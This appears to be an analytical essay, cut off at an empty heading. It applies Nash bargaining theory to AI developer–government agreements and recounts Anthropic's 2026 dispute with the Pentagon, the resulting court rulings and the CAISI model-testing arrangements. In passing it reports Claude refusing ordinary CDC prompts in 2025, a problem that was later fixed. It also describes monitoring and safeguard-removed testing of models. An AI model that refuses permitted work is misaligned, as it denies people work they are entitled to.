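# Governance agreements between AI developers and governments when bargaining power is unequal

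## How unequal bargaining power shapes an agreement

Governments and AI developers make agreements about how a company tests a powerful model before release, who may use the model and for what, and who gets the money. Courts will enforce some of these agreements, while others are little more than joint announcements. The most important companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable models of their time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The governments they deal with differ greatly in bargaining power. The United States can shut a company out of much of its home market, while a small country may buy access to a foreign model and have no substitute if the seller leaves.

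The parties seldom have equal power, and which one is stronger varies. Economists have had a formal theory of bargaining since 1950, and it explains fairly precisely how an advantage outside the negotiation leads to better terms in the agreement. It also helps assess whether rules fixed beforehand can protect each party from a very bad outcome.

### What each side brings

A frontier developer has the models, the people who know how to build and test them, and a great deal of money. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026). The US government office that tests such models, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*,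 2026). Anthropic took in that much roughly every 80 minutes that quarter. The office's British counterpart has about eight times the budget, equal to less than half a day of Anthropic's revenue.

Some members of Congress think the American figure is too low. A bill that a House committee advanced in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the office could hire. The cap may matter as much as the money, because a government that cannot examine a model itself has to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do.

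States also make the law, run the courts and are very large customers. Through export rules, permits and grid connections, they influence who gets chips and electricity. Access to both matters greatly to a company with Anthropic's obligations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing capacity and related infrastructure. That is about eleven years of sales at the October pace, and about half of it falls due by the end of 2030. Obligations this large make it hard for a company to withstand a long dispute with its own government.

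The government can also start a dispute without spending much. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier's product threatens national security, and it shuts the supplier out of covered contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said the move could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue.

A backstop power is a legal power that a state can use if a developer refuses to agree, such as a ban, a licence requirement or a fine. Nearly every state has some on paper, but how effective they are depends on the size of the state's market. When a small state bans a product, the company may hardly notice the lost sales, while the state's own hospitals and schools lose a tool they rely on.

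### Forms of agreement

The loosest form of agreement is a voluntary commitment, a public promise with no legal penalty of its own for breaking it. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intended cooperation, for example on testing or on training civil servants. It is usually more specific than a voluntary commitment, but in most cases it creates no duties that a court would enforce.

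A contract creates legal duties, and if one side breaks them, the other can sue, usually for money. But a contract binds only its parties, and only while it is in force. A government customer can often insist on a right to cancel.

A statute binds every company within its scope, whether or not the company agreed to it. There is room for bargaining when the statute has an opt-in code, a more detailed document that a company may sign as one way of showing that it meets the law. A company that declines to sign is still bound by the statute, so the code mostly affects how the company complies. A treaty binds states under international law and usually reaches companies only through each state's own legislation. Treaties rank as the most binding instrument because a government cannot lawfully escape one by changing its domestic law. They are not necessarily the most strongly enforced, and a developer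 may have more to fear from an ordinary statute that carries a large fine.

How long an agreement will last also depends much more on its exit clause, which sets the terms on which a party may leave, than on its position on this scale. A treaty that any member can quit at three months' notice gives the others about three months of protection.

### What each party stands to lose

A developer can be severely harmed if its government stops doing business with it and private customers follow. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar warning in Anthropic's share prospectus, that the company's dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases however the courts rule. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the company's political risks.

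A strong state has at least two conflicting concerns when it negotiates with an AI developer. It may fail to stop the release of a model that then helps someone attack its infrastructure, which is a reason to demand strict terms. But it may also find that its armed forces depend on a supplier that withdraws, or that a rival state has better models, which is a reason to maintain a close relationship with the developer. In the worst case, a weak state suddenly loses a service its administration depends on because of a decision made abroad, or keeps the service by giving up control of its data and any share in the profits.

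The public can lose the most, yet it signs none of these agreements. The prospectus describes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the possibility that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from one catastrophic incident. A government and a developer could also agree on domestic surveillance that benefits them both and harms citizens. Bargaining theory does not correct for this, because it includes only the gains of the parties to the agreement.

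### The Nash bargaining solution

The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no agreement, including any harm the other can then do to it. The mathematician John Nash built his theory of bargaining around it. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two well-informed and equally skilled bargainers should expect from a negotiation, and set four conditions on the answer. They should never settle for a deal when another would be better for both. If their situations are exactly alike, they should gain equally. If they would choose a certain deal from a list, they should still choose it after other deals are removed. And the result should not depend on the arbitrary units used to measure each person's satisfaction.

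The only rule that meets all of these conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, each measured from the disagreement point.

Two parties have 100 to divide, and without a deal the stronger would have 40 and the weaker 10. If the stronger receives *x*, it gains *x* − 40, and the weaker gains (100 − *x*) − 10, or 90 − *x*. The product of their gains, (*x* − 40)(90 − *x*), is largest when *x* is 65, midway between 40 and 90, so they settle at 65 and 35. Each then gains 25, and the product is 625, compared with 600 if they split the total 70 and 30. The deal creates a surplus of 50 that they share equally, so the unequal result comes entirely from what each would have without a deal.

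The even split of the surplus depends on the two sides having something like money, which both value alike and can transfer. Nash's paper also gives an example in which two people can only barter goods such as a book and a pen, and the trade with the highest product of gains gives one person 12 units and the other 5. Much of what governments and developers exchange, such as early access to a model or a promise about its use, looks more like barter, and neither side has the full knowledge that Nash assumed. Experiments with human bargainers have not consistently supported this formula or its rivals. The numbers can show which way a change pushes the terms, but not reliably predict a real settlement.

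### Bargaining weights

Nash also assumes equal skill, an assumption theorists soon relaxed. Anbarci and Sun credit John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with the first weighted version of the solution, in 1972. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, reached weighted solutions by dropping the condition that parties in identical situations must gain equally. Each party has a weight, the two weights add up to one, and the rule raises each party's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying the gains. When the parties are dividing money, each receives a share of the surplus equal to its weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the original disagreement payoffs, the stronger party gains 40 of the 50 in surplus and the weaker gains 10, so they end up with 80 and 20.

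The weights stand for whatever helps a party apart from its disagreement point. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) mentions patience, commitment and speed of action. Patience is the easiest to make precise. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns proposing how to split a surplus, and each values its share less the later they agree. If the offers follow each other quickly, a party that discounts the future at four times the other's rate gets a fifth of the surplus, which corresponds to the weight of 0.2. A government with an election coming, or a company with a large payment due, is in the position of the less patient party.

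Control of the bargaining process also matters. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information Bargaining* that Rubinstein's game becomes an ultimatum when it has only one round. The party that makes the only offer can then keep nearly the whole surplus, because even a small share leaves the other party better off than walking away.

Bargaining power, in the broad sense of a party's ability to get terms close to those it wants, depends on both the weights and the disagreement point. Distinguishing them is useful because a rule that fixes one may not affect the other.

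### Threats and floors

Nash's 1950 paper assumed that neither person could affect the other's welfare without the other's consent, but governments and developers can. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations with threats, where each side also tries to shift the disagreement point, the outcome if they fail to agree, in its own favor.

Suppose the stronger party would get 40 if talks failed, and it can lower the weaker party's disagreement payoff from 10 to −30 without reducing its own. The total to divide is still 100, but the surplus over disagreement rises from 50 to 90, because avoiding the harm counts as a gain. If they split that surplus equally, the stronger party gets 85 and the weaker party gets 15. The stronger party would have received 65 without the threat, so it gains 20 without carrying the threat out.

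| Situation | Disagreement payoffs | Weights | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 40 and 10 | equal | 65 and 35 |
| Threat | 40 and −30 | equal | 85 and 15 |
| Threat, with a rule that limits the damage | 40 and 0 | equal | 70 and 30 |
| Threat, with a rule that forbids it | 40 and 10 | equal | 65 and 35 |
| No threat, unequal weights | 40 and 10 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 80 and 20 |
| Threat and unequal weights | 40 and −30 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 112 and −12 |

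In the last row, the weaker party ends up with −12 under the deal, when it would have had 10 if the two had never met. It still signs, because refusing would leave it with −30. Mohseni shows this more generally in a model of humans bargaining with AI systems, where an agreement can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker side worse off than if it had never dealt with the stronger. Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement payoff. A small state's or company's willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence that the agreement benefited it.

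The example left out the harm that carrying out a threat does to the party making it. With equal weights, only the difference between the two disagreement payoffs affects the split. If carrying out the threat would also lower the stronger party's payoff by 40, the payoffs without a deal become 0 and −30, and the settlement returns to 65 and 35. A government that blacklists a supplier loses the supplier's product, so the threat improves the government's bargaining position less than it would if only the supplier were harmed.

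Once talks have failed, a party may not carry out a threat that would also harm itself. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) regard enforcing threats as a real problem in Nash's one-off game but a much smaller one when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. A large state and the developers on its territory deal with each other repeatedly, which is some reason to take their threats seriously.

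A floor is a limit, set before bargaining, on how badly off any party can end up. Some floors regulate the terms of the agreement, for instance with a minimum price. A floor can also protect a party purely by changing what happens without a deal. In the table, a rule that forbids the threat brings the settlement back to 65 and 35 without regulating the contract's terms. A court that can quickly suspend a punitive ban would protect a developer in this way. For a small state, the equivalent might be a duty on the company to keep its service running for a year after a contract lapses.

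A floor that only partly protects the weaker party still helps in proportion to how much it raises that party's disagreement payoff. With equal weights, each unit of increase adds half a unit to the weaker party's settlement. With a weight of 0.2 it adds 0.8, because a party that wins little of the surplus gets most of what it has from its disagreement point. Floors therefore help the worst bargainers most. However, they do not change the weights, so forbidding the threat in the last row gives the weaker party 20, not 35.

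Deciding which threats to forbid is harder. In Nash's sense, a fine for releasing an untested model and a blacklisting for refusing a contract term are both threats, because both lower what the developer gets if it refuses to agree. A rule that took away all of a state's backstop powers would protect developers very well but leave the public with little protection from them. The rule therefore has to separate retaliation from regulation, and Nash's model does not show how.

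### The commitment problem

Even a well-designed floor works only if it holds when someone wants to break it. A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it. Mohseni takes the idea from the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, who used it to explain wars. In their account, a party whose power is rising cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the declining party may prefer to act while it can.

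In the example, suppose that the stronger party will acquire its threat next year, and that the weaker party could prevent this now at a cost of 10. With prevention, the weaker party would get 35 next year, or 25 after the cost, compared with 15 if it waits. Both parties would do better than this if the stronger party promised the weaker one 30 and the weaker one did not prevent the threat. But both know that the stronger party could hold out for 85 next year despite its promise, so the weaker party chooses prevention.

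Some proposals have the parties agree before they know which of them will be stronger, partly because the stronger party can shape the terms in its favor. Signing early is not enough by itself, since the party restrained by the agreement's minimum terms may later be able to remove them. Lin and colleagues write that commitment can come from a party's wish to keep its reputation through repeated dealings, or from institutions such as legislation. Legislation is an awkward way for a government to commit itself, because a legislature can usually repeal its own laws.

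## Anthropic's contract with the US Department of War

In February 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic refused, and within a week the government had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude and formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other, and the litigation continues.

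The dispute is a useful test of bargaining theory because the government made explicit threats, set a deadline and then carried out one of the threats. It is also unusually well documented, because Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) draws on three months of emails between the negotiators and on many undisputed facts.

### The 2025 agreement

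US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to expand the department's use of AI. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling at about the same time, so the department had four frontier developers to choose from. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was taking in $200 million in little more than a day, so losing this contract alone would not have hurt it much.

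The usage policy for the department was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, the use of weapons that attack people without a human decision).

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. Once the department had installed a model, the company could not see the prompts, change the model or turn it off. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The limits were contractual, and Anthropic would have had trouble detecting a breach.

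For most of the relationship, the department did not treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the limits were in force, after 18 months of vetting. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

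In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December to early March.

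Amodei objected partly on technical grounds, because Anthropic did not think Claude was yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that legislators did not foresee when they wrote the existing law. If so, a promise to stay within the law gives the least protection in the cases that most worried Anthropic.

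On January 9 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This strengthened his negotiators' position because Michael could no longer quietly grant Anthropic an exception. Doing so would have contradicted a published order and given every other supplier a reason to ask for an exception. Mohseni lists commitment among the sources of bargaining weight, and issuing an order like this is a simple way for an official to commit.

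A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted to do neither of the things Anthropic prohibited, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides disagreed less about what the military would do with Claude than about who would decide, which is hard to settle by compromise. Michael said Anthropic's leaders suggested in December that the department could call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. They may have meant to be flexible, but Michael later described the suggestion as a demand for "an approval role" in military operations.

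Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He said the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei published a refusal on February 26.

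### The two threats

Without Hegseth's threats, the disagreement point (the outcome if the two sides reached no deal) would have been fairly mild for both. The department would have moved to another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do, and Anthropic would have lost a contract it could afford to lose.

Exclusion meant that Anthropic would lose far more by refusing. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other department-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Exclusion would also deprive the department of a product it valued. Compulsion would have worked mostly by improving the department's own position. The department would have had Claude without limits even if Anthropic refused, so it would have had little left to gain from a deal.

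In the earlier bargaining example, with equal weights and the department as the stronger party, payoffs of 40 and 10 without a deal lead to a settlement of 65 and 35. If exclusion lowered the no-deal payoffs to 30 for the department and −30 for Anthropic, the two would settle at 80 and 20. If compulsion instead made the no-deal payoffs 80 and 0, they would settle at 90 and 10, and 20 of the department's 25-point gain over the original settlement would come from the rise in its own no-deal payoff. The numbers are invented, and a clause about surveillance doesn't divide as neatly as money, but the example shows that exclusion helps the department by lowering Anthropic's no-deal payoff, while compulsion helps mainly by raising the department's own.

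On these numbers, the department should have preferred compulsion once Anthropic refused, but it chose exclusion. Perhaps compulsion was worth much less than 80, because a court might have blocked it and a government cannot easily force a company's engineers to do their best work. Exclusion also let every other supplier see what happened to Anthropic, which may have been a benefit that a two-party example leaves out. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company. A government that buys from several developers can gain from this even if it loses one of them.

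Lin also thought the two threats were inconsistent. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. She took this as evidence that the department did not really fear the company. The inference is strong if the danger is sabotage, because nobody would force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the military. It is weaker if the danger is the contract limits, since compulsion would have removed them. The threats were consistent as bargaining moves, because each would have left Anthropic worse off if it refused.

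### The orders against Anthropic

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, a ban that on its face covered business unrelated to defense. Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months.

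On March 3, after the announcements, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which dates from a 2010 concern about attacks through foreign-made technology, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power but defines the risk more broadly. Neither law clearly supported everything that Trump and Hegseth had announced. An early analysis in Lawfare pointed out that section 3252 applies only to Defense Department procurement, so a government-wide ban needed another legal basis.

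The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies acted on the president's post within hours or days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the orders. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

On March 2, Michael wrote the memorandum that justified the designation, in which he called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. On March 4, he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." So there was probably still a deal that both sides would have preferred to no deal. Nash's theory cannot explain why they failed to reach it, because the theory assumes that well-informed bargainers always reach such a deal.

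### The district court's ruling

Anthropic filed two suits on March 9 because Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 law to a separate court in Washington. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation on March 26. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that her decision led the administration to remove the labels and allow government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. Her final ruling, on August 27, favored Anthropic on nearly every claim.

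Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as a law about covert attacks and reasoned that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by openly and stubbornly insisting on a contract term.

She also found that the department had not followed the required procedure. Before making a designation, the secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain to congressional committees which such measures he considered. Hegseth asserted that there were none, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had looked. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. His four-page assessment is dated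 the first business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

The government's reasons also changed during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, and a week later Michael wrote only about the risk from updates. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the argument that it could not trust Anthropic.

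Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering the agencies to stop using Claude. Lin's order removed only the additional penalties. The department did not have to buy anything from Anthropic and could still end the relationship by lawful means.

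Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, objected to the ruling the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But he thought Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology.

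### The appeals court's ruling

The challenge under the 2018 law, however, failed. On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit left the designation in force in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The same three judges had already refused to suspend the designation on April 8. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao raised the unpredictability of AI models several times. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

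The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate", one of the verbs in the 2018 law's definition of supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes both opinions on this question. The majority thought the definition applied if anyone might manipulate how a product is built or runs and so deny its function. It said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the test was what the company does, whatever its motive. Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever.

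Henderson argued that "manipulate" means an intentionally subversive and deceptive act, because it appears alongside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that the law was not meant to cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She also warned that any developer that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking a designation.

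Under the majority's reading, the definition may cover the whole industry if motive does not matter, because every major developer trains its models to decline some requests, and a refusal could be described as denying a function. A company's safety would then depend mostly on how the secretary uses his discretion.

The training argument has some factual support. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a battle would be serious, and Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down unexpectedly. But the department tests each new version on prompts that imitate real tasks before installing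 it, and decides for itself when to switch. Such tests could well miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, but that is true of any developer's model and is not much of a reason to exclude only Anthropic's.

The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The timing does not settle this, because Amodei refused the term and made the public criticism in the same statement on February 26. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's finding, because he had made exclusion depend only on the contract term. Michael's memorandum supports Lin's view. In it, Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and a company's press statements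 have no obvious connection to how safe its software is.

The majority held that the department could exclude Anthropic before hearing its objections because it needed to act quickly. It also considered any missing notice harmless, because the department had sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to reconsider. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of section 3252, so both rulings can stand as interpretations of different statutes.

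On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta and a group of former national security officials also urged the court to grant a rehearing, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

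The case was still open on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it up, because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on, but they show that the panel's decision may not be final.

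### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth's remark about other vendors was probably the department's most effective argument in the February meeting. How well the department would do without a deal depended on how good the next supplier was and what that supplier would sign. If all four developers had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them or do without the best models. But Hegseth's January instruction covered every new AI contract, so any supplier that wanted one had a strong reason to accept the clause.

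OpenAI announced a deal with the department on February 27, hours after the government had said it would cut ties with Anthropic. The Information published a memo that Amodei reportedly sent to his staff at the time. In it, he dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the department were saying about the deal as lies. Amodei was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the department as a customer to OpenAI.

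The safety layer he described suggests a technical safeguard that could block requests, which Anthropic's two limits could not do. If the OpenAI deal did include such a safeguard, the department accepted a more direct form of control from OpenAI than the one it treated as a security threat from Anthropic. It may have trusted OpenAI more, or have known that the safeguard would not block its requests.

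Many employees of rival companies thought Anthropic's treatment threatened them too. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In the San Francisco case, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Their employers, however, had a commercial reason to take the business Anthropic was losing.

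### The supplier's veto

The government's best argument is that a military cannot depend on a supplier that may refuse its orders. Officers plan operations around the tools they have and cannot stop midway to negotiate with a company. The department had in mind a recent incident in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and there is no evidence that anyone tried to stop it. But a commander could reasonably wonder whether the company would object next time.

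The government also worried about limits that Anthropic had not yet asked for. In court its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). For the government, this is a commitment problem. Anthropic might sincerely promise to keep to two limits, but its models change every few months, and the company could more easily demand a third as the military came to rely on them. A government that foresees this may prefer to break with the supplier early, while leaving is still easy.

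Anthropic replied that the department could leave whenever it liked, and Amodei had offered several times to help it move to another vendor. A supplier that will help its customer replace it has much less of a veto than one the customer cannot do without, and it is hard to see why the department needed to do more than end the contract. Lin similarly noted that the department could use its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude, with Anthropic's cooperation.

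Defense contractors had built Claude into their own products, so ending Anthropic's contract would not have removed Claude from the department's systems. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid a slow inquiry into what each contractor was doing with Claude. Lin thought that existing rules on subcontractors could have dealt with this, and noted that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memorandum. Even so, Claude's presence in contractors' products is a better reason for some kind of exclusion than the sabotage theory. But it does not justify a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which Hegseth had no legal authority to impose, as the government's lawyers conceded.

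The government's conduct also showed how much it still depended on the company. It gave itself six months to stop using a product it called an unacceptable threat, a contradiction that Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit. If the department and Anthropic had agreed in 2025 on how the department would move to another supplier, and what each owed the other in the meantime, that clause would have answered part of the concern about a veto. It would also have given the department less of an excuse for emergency measures.

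### Which protections worked

Anthropic's protections before the dispute came from its contract, procurement law and the Constitution. Most of them took effect only when a judge enforced them.

| Protection | Result | Days after February 27 |
|---|---|---|
| The two limits in the contract | Anthropic kept them, but they did not prevent retaliation | – |
| Steps required before a section 3252 designation | Hegseth did not properly complete them | – |
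| Emergency relief in San Francisco | Lin suspended the general ban, the contractor ban and the section 3252 designation | 27 |
| Emergency relief in Washington | The D.C. Circuit refused it | 40 |
| Final ruling in San Francisco | Lin ruled the same measures unlawful | 181 |
| Final ruling in Washington | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law | 210 |

The procedural steps in section 3252 should have been the first safeguard to take effect. They are meant to make the secretary consider milder measures and to let Congress check that he has. Hegseth's letters to the committees left out the required explanation, and the committees did not ask for it. Steps like these are a weak safeguard because they rely on the stronger party to restrain itself, and here that party had already announced its decision.

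The emergency order of March 26 helped Anthropic the most. Lin issued it 17 days after Anthropic sued, before most contractors and agencies had finished replacing Claude. Her final ruling came on August 27, the day the six-month phase-out that Trump and Hegseth had announced would have ended, so by itself it would have been too late. For a company that can lose customers within a week, the speed of a court's response matters nearly as much as its final decision.

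But the order did not cover the 2018 law, and the designation under that law has applied throughout. Anthropic had to win under both statutes to get back into the department's supply chain, because either one was enough to keep it out. Protection against one government power is much less useful when the government has another that does nearly the same thing.

The courts did block the most damaging measures. Anthropic is still shut out of the department's systems, including those that contractors run for it, but other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may buy it for their other work. As in the bargaining example, the courts provided a partial floor. The next developer to negotiate with the department will know that refusing a contract term can lead to a designation that survives in court.

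Anthropic also had some protection that did not come from the law, because it had something the government badly wanted. On April 7 it announced Mythos, a powerful new model, and a project to use it for cyber defense. Ten days later senior White House officials were discussing possible collaboration with Amodei, and according to news reports the National Security Agency and NASA began to use the model. The government's interest made a complete break more damaging to both sides. A less advanced company could not count on this protection.

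Anthropic's legal position could still get worse. Axios (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026) expected the government to appeal Lin's final ruling, and a higher court could restore the wider measures she blocked.

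## US government control over the release of new models

The Pentagon dispute was about what one customer could do with Claude. During the same months, other parts of the US government began to influence which new models Anthropic and its rivals could release, and to whom. Officials described nearly all of these arrangements as voluntary. But the government can also require a company to get a licence before letting foreigners use a product, and in June 2026 it imposed that requirement on two Anthropic models three days after their release.

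A developer that agrees to a voluntary test knows about the licensing power, so its consent depends partly on what it expects to happen if it refuses.

### The CAISI testing agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

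The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that had not yet been released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, because testers learn little about what a model could do for an attacker if it refuses all their requests. Staff from other agencies can join the evaluations, and CAISI can run tests in classified settings.

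Developers get feedback from the tests and decide for themselves what to change. NIST has not announced any power to delay or block a release, or any rule that keeps findings within CAISI. Since staff from across the government take part in the tests, a developer has to assume that a worrying result will reach officials who can restrict the model.

The public soon saw less of this work. Within a week of the May announcement, the Commerce Department removed details of the new agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

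### The June executive order

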